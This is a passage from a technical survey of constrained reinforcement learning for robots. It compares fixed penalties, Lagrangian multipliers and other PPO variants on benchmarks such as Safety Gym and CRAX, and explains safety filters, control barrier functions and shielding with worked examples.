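| PPO | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.19 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.07 |
| P3O | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.0013% | 25.65 |
| APPO | 0.71% | 0.13% | 0.011% | 26.93 |
| PPO-EAL | 0.72% | 0.094% | 0.0042% | 27.54 |
| PPO-EAL-m | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.59 |

PPO-EAL-m earned about 2 percent more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, and both met all three limits. P3O stayed far below the position limit and earned the least, as one would expect if κ was too large. On the cart-pole, all the methods' rewards were within half a percent of each other. On the arm, PPO-EAL-m (33.69), APPO (33.76) and P3O (33.29) earned about the same, while PPO-Lagrangian earned only 18.66.

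The PPO-EAL rows for the four-legged robot each come from a single seed. When Ding and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds, PPO-EAL clearly met the limits with only one, came close with another and failed with three. Its average torque violation was 0.0084 percent, well over the limit. PPO-EAL-m met all three limits on average, but two of its five policies failed, which matters to an engineer who has to install one policy. Ding and colleagues don't report five-seed results for PPO-Lagrangian, so its success with one seed doesn't show that it is more reliable.

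Ding and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm fitting a gear onto a shaft. PPO-EAL succeeded in 80 percent of 20 trials, compared with 30 percent for ordinary PPO. Peak contact force in successful trials was 53.4 newtons with ordinary PPO, 28.7 with PPO-EAL and 21.5 with PPO-EAL-m. Training used a threshold of 15 newtons but allowed violations in up to 0.2 percent of samples, so a policy can meet the requirement and still have higher peaks. The hardware comparison doesn't include a fixed penalty or PPO-Lagrangian, so the improvement may come from penalizing force at all rather than from the quadratic term.

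To test sensitivity to q, they multiplied it by 10, 20, 50 and 100 on the four-legged robot. They report that the policy met the limits up to 20 times the default and failed at 50 and 100 times, and they suggest that a large q amplifies noise. But they count the runs at 10 and 20 times as successes based on the final values. Averaged over the last 100 training iterations, the run at 10 times exceeded the torque limit and the run at 20 times exceeded the position limit. Since changing the seed alone can turn a success into a failure, these runs don't establish a safe range for q.

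The researchers tested most directly whether the method still needs tuning by changing the limits and keeping every other setting the same. Of six sets of limits, PPO-EAL met only the default one. It failed even when they doubled the torque limit and left the other two unchanged. PPO-EAL-m met three of the six, by their count, and narrowly missed a fourth. The two strictest torque settings may have been too demanding, but the other failures suggest that the designer would have to retune the method or train several seeds for each new set of limits.

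## How do penalties and constraint methods compare in benchmark tests?

In benchmark tests with an untuned penalty weight, fixed-penalty PPO exceeds the cost limit much more often than PPO-Lagrangian, and by a much larger margin. The gap grows as the tasks get harder. There is far less evidence about well-tuned weights, because most benchmarks leave out fixed penalties and the others run most of their tests at one default weight.

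### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues ran the first large comparison, using three seeds in each of the 18 Safety Gym environments that pose a safety problem. Scores are relative to ordinary PPO's, and a violation of 0 means the policy met the cost limit of 25.

| Method | Return | Violation | Return, Point | Return, Car | Return, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
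| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |

PPO-Lagrangian kept about a quarter of PPO's return and removed almost all of the excess cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) kept more than three-quarters of the return but left more than half of the excess cost. On a task where ordinary PPO had a cost of 100, these scores would mean costs of about 27 for PPO-Lagrangian and 69 for CPO.

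At each update, CPO uses the latest batch to estimate how a small change to the policy would affect return and cost. It then solves for the change that raises return most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the KL divergence within a bound. The cost estimate is a linear approximation around the current policy, so the new policy can exceed the limit even when the calculation is exact.

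Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's excess cost to approximation errors of this kind. Their result contradicted earlier tests by Achiam and colleagues, in which CPO kept to its limits better than a learned multiplier did. Ray and colleagues inferred that the Safety Gym environments are harder than the earlier ones.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between robots. With Point and Car, PPO-Lagrangian earned about 36% of PPO's return. On the six tasks with the four-legged Doggo, its policy was safe but earned no return, although ordinary PPO taught Doggo to walk.

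Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand and cautioned that the scores don't represent the best each could do. They did not test a fixed penalty, so their 2019 benchmark compares different ways of enforcing an average-cost limit with one another. Their case against fixed penalties rested on the argument about choosing β in advance and on other researchers' experiments.

### One weight on 24 CRAX settings

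In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained ordinary PPO, fixed-penalty PPO and six constraint methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. They used a cost limit of 25 throughout and a penalty weight of 1.

The Point robot reaches goals in one task, pushes a block in another and drives in a circle in a third. A humanoid must run below a speed limit in one task and crouch under a low ceiling in another. The other robots are a two-legged walker that must step around hazards, a six-legged robot that must keep certain feet off the ground, and an arm that reaches for targets.

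One of the methods, CRPO, takes a step to increase reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it isn't, so it has no penalty weight. The table gives the share of tasks on which each method's average cost was below 25, and the number of settings in which it earned the most reward among methods with an average cost below 25.

| Method | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe, all levels | Highest safe reward (of 24) |
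|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 2 |
| Fixed-penalty PPO | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with PID control | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| Sauté PPO | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% | 3 |

The methods also differed in how far they exceeded the cost limit, which these percentages don't show. PPO-Lagrangian failed in one setting, with a cost of 25.3, and P3O failed in seven, with costs from 25.2 to 29.0. Fixed-penalty PPO failed in 12 settings, with costs from 33.8 to 418, and nine of those costs were more than twice the limit. If any cost up to 30 counted as safe, PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and P3O would pass in all 24 settings, and fixed-penalty PPO would still pass in only 12.

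The last column is much less robust. With the same tolerance, CRPO would have the highest safe reward in seven settings, P3O and FOCOPS in six each, and PPO-Lagrangian in none. One of P3O's eight wins is also meaningless, because it earned 0.1 on level 3 of the six-legged task while the other safe methods earned 0.0.

P3O's rewards came with more unsafe behavior during training. Tomilin and colleagues compared P3O, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and PID control on level 1. P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the largest excess cost on every task where any method exceeded the limit, except the circle task. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its average excess cost over all of training was larger than the limit itself. PID control had less excess cost than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit.

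P3O's low initial penalty factor probably explains much of this. CRAX starts the factor, κ, at 0.01, multiplies it by 1.1 when cost is too high and by 0.9 otherwise, and caps it at 50. It therefore takes at least 49 increases for κ to reach 1, and until then P3O trains almost like ordinary PPO. Because κ keeps changing, these results are evidence for an adjustable weight more than for an exact penalty.

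### Where the fixed penalty went wrong

The next table compares fixed-penalty PPO with PPO-Lagrangian task by task. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

| Task | Level 1, fixed | Level 1, multiplier | Level 2, fixed | Level 2, multiplier | Level 3, fixed | Level 3, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 27.1 / 10.2 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 23.5 / 50.2 | 16.7 / 7.3 | 14.8 / 87.5 | 7.0 / 18.8 |
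| Point, block | 26.9 / 150.8 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 40.1 / 333.0 | 10.9 / 24.4 | 39.5 / 418.0 | 5.8 / 24.9 |
| Point, circle | 103.8 / 11.9 | 89.9 / 25.3 | 82.8 / 9.3 | 64.5 / 24.2 | 80.8 / 38.1 | 53.5 / 18.7 |
| Arm, targets | 82.6 / 19.8 | 100.2 / 23.9 | 144.9 / 51.4 | 66.6 / 24.9 | 78.6 / 36.4 | 18.5 / 23.1 |
| Two legs, hazards | 7,164 / 7.8 | 8,974 / 16.6 | 5,121 / 7.8 | 6,823 / 20.0 | 4,303 / 8.9 | 2,076 / 14.8 |
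| Humanoid, speed | 2,221 / 1.0 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 1,542 / 0.4 | 1,594 / 13.9 | 887 / 1.5 | 844 / 14.5 |
| Humanoid, ceiling | 3,874 / 15.0 | 2,793 / 6.4 | 3,657 / 33.8 | 1,703 / 5.5 | 3,754 / 57.5 | 1,984 / 6.2 |
| Six legs, feet up | 8.6 / 23.0 | 15.5 / 9.6 | 16.3 / 56.7 | 4.9 / 8.8 | 17.5 / 115.8 | 0.0 / 1.4 |

On the ceiling task, the penalty weight of 1 was clearly too small, since returns are in the thousands and costs are in the tens. At level 2, P3O had a return of 2,311 and a cost of 4.5. Moving from the fixed-penalty policy to P3O's would lose about 46 units of reward for each unit of cost avoided, so at a weight of 1 it would lower the objective that PPO maximizes.

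On the block-pushing task at level 3, by contrast, FOCOPS earned a reward of 40.8 with a cost of 24.3, while fixed-penalty PPO earned 39.5 with a cost of 418. The FOCOPS policy has a higher penalized return at every penalty weight, so the unsafe policy wasn't optimal under any weight, and PPO failed to find the better one. In eight of the 12 settings where fixed-penalty PPO exceeded the cost limit, at least one other method earned more reward at a lower cost.

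On level 1 of the humanoid speed-limit task, ordinary PPO outperforms fixed-penalty PPO even when its cost is subtracted from its reward. With a weight of 1, reward minus weighted cost is about 4,223 (5,376 − 1,153) for ordinary PPO's policy and only about 2,220 for the fixed-penalty policy. Fixed-penalty PPO may have become too cautious early in training, but the software could also be applying a larger weight than the nominal one. The shared CRAX settings multiply rewards by 0.1. If the software subtracts the cost after this scaling, a weight of 1 acts as a weight of 10, at which ordinary PPO's policy would score about −6,150 and the fixed-penalty policy about 2,210.

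The fixed penalty outperformed PPO-Lagrangian in some settings. On the first two levels of the circle task, it earned more reward at less than half the cost. On level 3 of the two-legged task, it earned more than twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian and had the highest safe reward of any method. It met the cost limit in 12 settings and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in five of them. PPO-Lagrangian had a near-perfect safety record at the harder levels, but its rewards there were very low on several tasks and fell to zero for the six-legged robot.

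### How fair the comparison was

Tomilin and colleagues ran two sets of tuning experiments on three of the level 1 tasks. In the first, they varied general settings such as the learning rate for PPO-Lagrangian, PID control, P3O and FOCOPS. In the second, they varied the safety settings of those four methods and Sauté PPO. Neither set includes fixed-penalty PPO, so they apparently never tuned its penalty weight for CRAX.

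The other methods had no task-by-task tuning in the main results either, and could manage without it because they correct their own weights. When Tomilin and colleagues raised the learning rate of PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier from 3 to 30, its cost rose only from 24.5 to 25.0 on the goal task, but from 24.0 to 28.3 on the arm task. In another experiment, PPO-Lagrangian adapted to cost limits of 15, 25 and 35 in every environment. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward by more than loosening it by 10 increased it, as expected in theory for a concave trade-off.

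The limit of 25 was also too loose to test the safety methods in three settings, because ordinary PPO met it on the first two levels of the two-legged task and the first level of the ceiling task. Excluding these settings, fixed-penalty PPO was safe in 9 of the remaining 21, or 43 percent.

General PPO settings mattered more than many of the safety settings. CRAX uses a clipping range of ε = 0.3, although Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2. The table gives rewards on level 1 of the block-pushing task after 300 million steps, with three seeds.

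| Method | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| PPO with PID control | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 |

The costs stayed between 24.6 and 25.9. FOCOPS, which doesn't use clipping, earned 50.3 with its usual settings, so one change to PPO moved all three methods from behind FOCOPS to ahead of it. Giving PPO a stronger incentive to vary its actions had a similar effect, raising the three methods' rewards to between 70 and 75. Fixed-penalty PPO used the same clipping range of 0.3 in the main results and might have improved just as much at 0.1, but Tomilin and colleagues did not test it there.

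The scores on the goal task are also hard to explain. At level 2, ordinary PPO earned 30.0, while P3O earned 64.1 and FOCOPS earned 73.3. A safety constraint can't increase the best achievable return, so ordinary PPO must have been far from the best policy. The eight methods fall into two groups, with five scoring between 17 and 30 and three between 61 and 73. Level 3 shows a similar split. Poor PPO settings or a change to the task between runs could have caused this. Either way, the wins by P3O and FOCOPS on these two levels are weak evidence about how to handle constraints.

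### How many seeds a ranking needs

CRAX runs fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could measure how much chance affects its scores. They trained every method with 20 seeds on all eight level 1 tasks and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals from smaller numbers of seeds. Averaged over the tasks, the intervals extended about 90 percent of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five.

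The intervals narrowed slowly after that. With the ten seeds used for the main results, they were about 5 percent on the easiest tasks and 30 percent on the hardest, where some runs never learned anything useful.

Three seeds can also give false confidence. On the arm and block-pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. The average from a small sample can be far off. In the published main results, PPO-Lagrangian earned 100.2 on level 1 of the arm task with ten seeds, but in the tuning experiments it earned 56.8 with three seeds, at the same settings and training length.

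By this measure, most differences in reward between neighboring methods in CRAX are too small to trust on the harder tasks. But costs of 151, 333 and 418 are too far above the limit of 25 to be due to chance. Safety Gym uses only three seeds per task, but its main scores are averages over 18 tasks. If the errors on different tasks are independent and about equally large, averaging cuts them to about a quarter. The large gaps between PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are therefore more reliable than they would be on a single task with three seeds.

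### Whether the ranking holds elsewhere

Safety-Gymnasium is the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Tomilin and colleagues checked CRAX against it by training PPO-Lagrangian on the same Ant robot speed-limit task in both. In each benchmark, returns approached 3,000 and costs fluctuated around 25. The navigation tasks in CRAX are harder than the Safety-Gymnasium originals, so only the ranking of the methods is comparable on those tasks.

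OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists results on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each run lasted 10 million steps, one-fiftieth as long as the runs in CRAX. The table shows the number of tasks with an average cost of 25 or less, and the average reward and cost over the eight navigation tasks.

| Method | Speed-limit tasks within limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks within limit (of 8) | Navigation reward | Navigation cost |
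|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 25.8 | 184.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 4.6 | 32.6 |
| PPO with PID control | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
| P3O | 4 | 0 | −0.1 | 50.3 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | 33.7 |
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 40.1 |
| PPO with early termination | 6 | 8 | 8.8 | 23.8 |

P3O had the most wins in CRAX but did worst here, earning almost no reward on the navigation tasks and exceeding every cost limit. One reason may be that OmniSafe's version keeps κ fixed, while the CRAX version adjusts it. The shorter training may also have hurt P3O. PPO-Lagrangian reduced PPO's navigation cost by more than 80 percent but stayed within the limit on only three of the eight tasks, far from its record in CRAX.

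Early-terminated PPO, which ends an episode once its cost reaches the limit, did best on navigation and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks. Ending the episode acts as a penalty with no weight to choose. On five of these tasks, the cost was exactly 25.00 with no variation, which means the simulator stopped the robot every time. The low costs are therefore not evidence that the robot learned to avoid hazards, and an engineer could use this method only on a machine that can stop safely mid-task.

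Two newer papers report worse results for PPO-Lagrangian on Safety-Gymnasium. In *SteinGate* (2026), both PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit for sustained periods, while CPO earned relatively high returns at costs near or above the limit. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian often ended with poor reward, poor safety or both. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO were safer on some of the harder tasks, but often with negative reward. Each paper proposes its own method, so the older methods may have been tuned less carefully.

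*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested an older set of methods on robots that included arms, a drone and walking machines. The team built every method on TRPO, tuned the settings specific to each method and set the cost limit to zero. Of the types they compared, methods with learned multipliers were the safest but gave up a lot of reward on complex robots. CPO and a closely related method kept nearly all of the unconstrained reward but were less safe, especially on complex robots. Neither type reliably reached zero violations.

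In both Safety Gym and GUARD, CPO earned more reward than methods with learned multipliers, but at a higher cost. The same was true against PPO-Lagrangian on OmniSafe's navigation tasks, but TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward than CPO there (8.0 against 7.8) at a much lower cost (28.7 against 40.1). Other parts of the ranking, including P3O's lead and PPO-Lagrangian's near-perfect safety, depend on the benchmark, the implementation and the length of training.

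These comparisons provide almost no evidence about fixed penalties, which are absent from Safety Gym, OmniSafe, GUARD and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

### Direct tests of a fixed penalty

*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) compares a fixed penalty with a learned multiplier directly, using PPO for both. Several agents had to collect data and then reach their final positions. One version charged a large fixed penalty if they failed, another used a Lagrangian penalty and a third ignored the final requirement. With ten seeds and three sets of training settings, the agents took these numbers of steps to finish:

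| Method | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Large fixed penalty | 105.8 ± 33.8 |
| No penalty | 27.8 ± 0.7 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 18.1 ± 0.8 |

The large penalty did much worse than no penalty. Failed runs counted as the maximum time, so the high average time probably reflects many failures. The requirement concerned finishing the task, not safety. The comparison also includes only one penalty size, and a smaller penalty might have done much better.

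Girgis and colleagues varied the penalty weights on a small task in which the agent had to avoid lava and keep a battery charged. They tried nine fixed weights for lava, from 0 to 1, and two for the battery. When they added the penalties to the reward before rescaling, even the smallest positive lava weight, 0.01, reduced visits to lava almost to the minimum. When they rescaled the reward and penalties separately before adding them, the agents reached the goal more often and results varied less between seeds.

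These results come from GRPO rather than PPO, so the numbers may not carry over. But the same nominal weights led to different behavior, so a benchmark that tests one weight in one implementation covers only a small part of what a designer could do with a fixed penalty.

### Why tuned penalties remain an open case

The CRAX and HASARD results are good evidence against using one penalty weight for every task. A designer who did so would exceed the limit by a wide margin on many tasks and leave much of the allowance unused on others. The results don't show how a weight tuned for each task would compare.

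Tuning the fixed penalty's weight could improve its results, though some tasks call for a smaller weight and others a larger one. In ten of the 12 CRAX settings where the fixed penalty met the limit, its cost was 15 or less, so PPO might have earned more reward with a smaller weight and still met the limit. On the ceiling task, a larger weight would probably have reduced the cost. The effect of tuning is less clear on the block-pushing task, where PPO missed a policy that was better at every weight. A larger penalty might steer training towards that policy, or it might stop the robot from pushing the block at all. The sweep of fixed multipliers by Spoor and colleagues comes closest to a test of tuned penalties, but it covers only a few tasks.

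Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. On one graphics processor, 500 million steps of PPO on the CRAX arm task took 13 minutes. At that speed, the 54-run search described earlier would take about 12 hours. Repeating it for all 24 settings would take about 12 days if the other tasks ran as fast. Tomilin and colleagues' whole evaluation took two weeks.

A fair comparison would require tuning the constraint methods about as much as the fixed penalty. Changing only the clipping range tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the block-pushing task, so a carefully tuned fixed penalty could beat the published PPO-Lagrangian score and still lose to a tuned PPO-Lagrangian.

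## What do hard constraints achieve that penalties do not?

A penalty lowers the reward for unsafe actions, but the robot can still take them. A hard constraint works outside the reward. For example, a safety filter overrides unsafe commands before they reach the motors. This can keep the robot safe from the first step of training, which no penalty weight can do because PPO has not yet learned to avoid the penalty. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the filter's model of the robot. In tests, filters with learned or approximate models have still allowed some violations.

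### When a filter has to act

Suppose a car travels towards an obstacle at v = 10 m/s and can brake at b = 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v²/(2b) = 10²/(2·5) = 10 m

The filter therefore has to start braking 10 m before the obstacle. If braking starts with only 9 m left, the car will hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s, even under full braking.

A real filter checks at intervals, so it has to act a little earlier. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 1 m between checks, and the filter must brake whenever the gap is under 11 m. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter must also allow for the extra speed and should approve the command only if the gap is at least 11.4 m.

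With a filter, the designer supplies the braking rule in advance, so PPO doesn't have to learn it from collisions.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Masking suits robots that choose from a short list of actions. It sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If a policy gives left, right and stop probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and left is forbidden, the new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. PPO then computes its probability ratios from the masked probabilities, since those are the ones the robot sampled from.

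Motor commands usually vary continuously, so unsafe actions can't simply be removed from a list. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) describes three alternatives. Replacement substitutes a prepared safe action, such as standing still, for an unsafe one. Resampling draws new actions from the policy until one passes the check or the software stops trying. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Researchers often use the term "shield" for a filter that monitors and overrides actions.

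As an optimization problem, projection reads:

minimize ‖a − a_PPO‖² over a, subject to a ∈ A_safe(s)

Here a_PPO is the proposed action and A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s. If the proposed action is already safe, the answer is a_PPO itself.

The problem is easy to solve when the predicted cost is linear in the action. Gal Dalal and colleagues used this in 2018 to build a safety layer, which learns the linear prediction from data. Suppose a robot has two motor commands, a₁ and a₂, its predicted cost at the next step is 0.1 + 0.4a₁ + 0.3a₂, and the limit is 0.3. The policy proposes (1, 1), which has a predicted cost of 0.8 and so exceeds the limit by 0.5. Dividing this excess by 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 gives 2. The safety layer subtracts 2 × (0.4, 0.3) from the proposal, leaving (0.2, 0.4), which has a predicted cost of exactly 0.3.

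The number 2 is a Lagrange multiplier for minimizing half the squared distance. PPO-Lagrangian applies one multiplier to a whole batch, while a safety layer computes a new one for every action. The safety layer's multiplier is zero whenever the proposed action is safe.

A control barrier function tells the filter how strongly to act as danger approaches. It is a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. For the car, one choice is the gap minus the stopping distance:

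h = gap − v²/(2b)

The filter allows only actions that keep h from falling too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The designer picks the positive number α. As h approaches zero, its permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so the car never crosses the edge. For an acceleration u, the condition becomes u ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1). At 10 m/s, with b = 5 and α = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Result if PPO proposes +2 m/s² |
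|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | +5 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

A larger α lets the car keep its speed longer and then brake harder. At α = 2, the car could still hold its speed with 15 m left.

### What the guarantee depends on

The braking filter assumes that the car can slow down at 5 m/s². If the road allows only 4 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 12.5 m. The filter still starts braking 10 m from the obstacle, so the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s even though the software worked as designed.

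The designer can protect against this with an error bound. If braking is never weaker than 4 m/s², a filter designed for 4 m/s² is safe on any road, but on a good road it brakes 2.5 m earlier than necessary. Sensor errors need a margin too. If the measured gap can be 0.5 m too large, the filter has to start braking 0.5 m earlier.

The system also has to start in a safe state. If a filter takes over when the car is 8 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, it can reduce the damage but can't prevent the collision.

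Finally, a safe backup action must exist in every state the filter lets the robot reach. For the car, the backup is full braking, which is enough as long as h isn't negative. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so its filter has to verify that a safe path continues beyond the next few seconds. Theile and colleagues consider a perfect filter for such an aircraft extremely hard to derive.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) prove a probabilistic safety guarantee. Their method trains a backup policy to minimize the probability of a violation. Before each action, a shield estimates this probability, assuming the robot takes the action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below the limit for that step, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

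If the risk budgets for all steps add up to at most ε, and the backup policy has a violation probability below ε from every starting state, the probability of any violation is at most ε. This bounds the share of unsafe episodes, so it is weaker than a hard constraint unless the risk is zero. With ε = 5 percent split equally across 1,000 steps, the shield could approve an action only if its risk were below 0.005 percent. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that an equal split is typically too conservative.

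Their proof works for any task policy. Even if the robot proposed random actions, the bound would still hold if the shield's risk estimates were correct. By contrast, the theorems about large penalties cover only optimal policies.

### A robot arm and an aircraft

Theile and colleagues tested PPO on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target among up to 20 spherical obstacles. The simulation ignored inertia, so the arm could stop instantly. This made a perfect one-step filter possible, with standing still as the backup. A collision or other violation ended the episode. The researchers trained three agents with each method and plotted the median and range.

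PPO-Lagrangian earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO and had fewer violations, but still some. PPO with replacement had none, but it learned poorly at first, presumably because the filter replaced most of the actions it proposed early on with no movement. Resampling sped up learning at first but later made it unstable. Theile and colleagues suspect that rejecting samples made PPO's probability ratios wrong, since the robot's actions no longer came from the distribution that PPO assumed.

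Projection learned faster than both PPO-Lagrangian and ordinary PPO and reached a higher return. Theile and colleagues' method, action mapping, did slightly better and had fewer violations than projection. It first uses the filter's model to train a network to generate safe actions, then trains PPO to choose among them. The network sometimes generates an unsafe action, so action mapping alone does not guarantee safety. Adding replacement as a last check removed all violations and gave the best return of any method.

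This shows that preventing violations can help a robot learn its task, although the comparison gave the filter methods a large advantage. They had a perfect collision model, while PPO-Lagrangian had to learn about collisions from experience. An engineer without such a model can't expect the same gain.

In the second test, an aircraft flying at constant speed had to collect targets among obstacles. The filter was only approximate here, checking 64 points along a short planned curve and looking about two decisions ahead. The learner was soft actor-critic, not PPO. The version with a learned multiplier violated the constraints slightly less often than the ordinary version but failed to learn the task. Projection achieved much higher reward, and action mapping did best, but neither could guarantee safety.

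Projection also works less well with an approximate model, because it moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the set that the model considers safe, where a small error can make the action unsafe. Theile and colleagues had to give the projection method extra distance from obstacles and a tighter limit on turns. They also tested how accurate the model needed to be for action mapping. Checking only 4 points along each curve gave results barely better than ordinary soft actor-critic, and checking more than 32 made little further difference.

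### Penalties against a shield in a simulated city

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with penalties, a learned multiplier and a shield. A simulated car had to reach a goal on a city grid without hitting pedestrians, who stood on the shortest route during school hours. A large map also had a forbidden military zone. On a smaller map, the car repeated its previous move with probability 0.3, so it couldn't always stop or turn in time.

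The policy chose among four options, which are actions that last several steps. Each drove the car in one direction to the next intersection. The shield multiplied the probability of each option by the estimated chance that the car would complete it safely, then rescaled the results. If those chances were all 0 or 1, this would be ordinary masking. A logic program rated the safety of single moves, and a separate critic learned from those ratings how safe a whole option was.

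Ascari and colleagues first tried six penalties for a violation, with five seeds each. The violations are totals over training.

| Penalty | Large map: return | Large map: violations | Small map: return | Small map: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 139.9 | 0.716 | 112.0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 144.4 | 0.693 | 110.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 146.9 | 0.681 | 110.0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 139.4 | 0.704 | 104.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 146.7 | 0.702 | 94.1 |
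| 1.0 | 0 | 144.5 | 0.679 | 98.6 |

On the large map, even the smallest penalty stopped the car from learning to reach the goal. The untrained car probably hit something on most of its long trips and learned to avoid the penalty by not going far, so it got stuck just as it would by standing still. The penalty can't have made reaching the goal not worthwhile, since PPO without a penalty learned to do it and successful methods earned a reward of about 0.6. A violation also ended the episode, so an unsafe route earned nothing even without the penalty.

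The learned multiplier could solve the large map, but only with suitable settings. With a cost limit of 0.05 and three seeds per setting, the results were:

| Learning rate of the multiplier | Return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.608 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 0.602 | 773 |
| 0.05 | 0.094 | 339 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 211 |

Faster learning rates reduced violations mainly because the car stopped doing the task. On the small map, all 16 combinations of limit and learning rate worked, with returns of 0.70 to 0.75 and 77 to 95 violations.

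In the main comparison, which used ten seeds, a shield whose critic learned during training had 83 percent fewer violations than the multiplier method on the large map and 80 percent fewer on the small one, with near-optimal returns on both. On the small map, it also had 79 percent fewer violations than the best penalty. When Ascari and colleagues trained the critic beforehand, the shield had 99 percent fewer violations than either method on the small map and almost none on the large one. That count may leave out violations that occurred while collecting data for the critic, which would matter on a real machine.

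Looking several steps ahead also mattered. With a shield that checked only the next move, the agent never learned to reach the goal on the large map. On the small map, shields for whole options led to 75 to 98 percent fewer violations than the one-step shield.

Most of the benefit came during training, since several methods ended with near-optimal policies on the small map. The results assume correct safety rules, noise-free sensors and a set of options chosen in advance. The shield makes risky options less likely but rules them out only if their estimated chance of success is zero.

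### Recovery-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli tested their shield on nine tasks small enough for the learner to store a separate value for every state and action. The shielded learner used tabular Q-learning, which keeps these values in a table, and they compared it with PPO-Lagrangian and other methods over ten seeds. Each task required a safety probability between 95 and 99 percent.

Going by the published averages, the shield met the safety requirement on five of the nine tasks, whether it used a model learned from experience or no model. PPO-Lagrangian met it on three. On one of those three, a bridge-crossing task, PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward, while the shield earned almost the maximum. On another, PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than the shield. Some of the failures to meet the requirement were small enough to be due to chance.

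A small version of Pac-Man, with a required safety probability of 99 percent, shows how much the model matters:

| Method | Return | Probability of a safe episode |
|---|---|---|
| Shield with the exact model | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| Shield with a learned model | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| Shield with no model | 0.912 | 89.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.978 | 89.1% |

With the exact model, the shield was safe and barely reduced the return. With a learned model, it eliminated nearly all the return and still narrowly missed the safety requirement. With no model, it was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian, but its return was slightly lower.

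For larger tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated by that model. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shielded DreamerV3 agent scored 3,140 with a violation rate of 0.00044, while PPO-Lagrangian scored 506 with a rate of 0.00256. Most of this gap probably comes from the difference in learning algorithms, because DreamerV3 with no safety method scored 2,440 with a rate of 0.00053.

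The Safety Gym results are more informative because all three methods use DreamerV3. The penalty method is an augmented Lagrangian. Each cell gives the return followed by the violation rate, over five seeds.

| Task | No safety method | Augmented Lagrangian | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier goals | 22.2 / 0.056 | 19.1 / 0.011 | 17.3 / 0.005 |
| Point, harder goals | 20.6 / 0.188 | 12.7 / 0.034 | 7.9 / 0.021 |
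| Car, easier goals | 17.4 / 0.084 | 11.2 / 0.044 | 7.6 / 0.004 |

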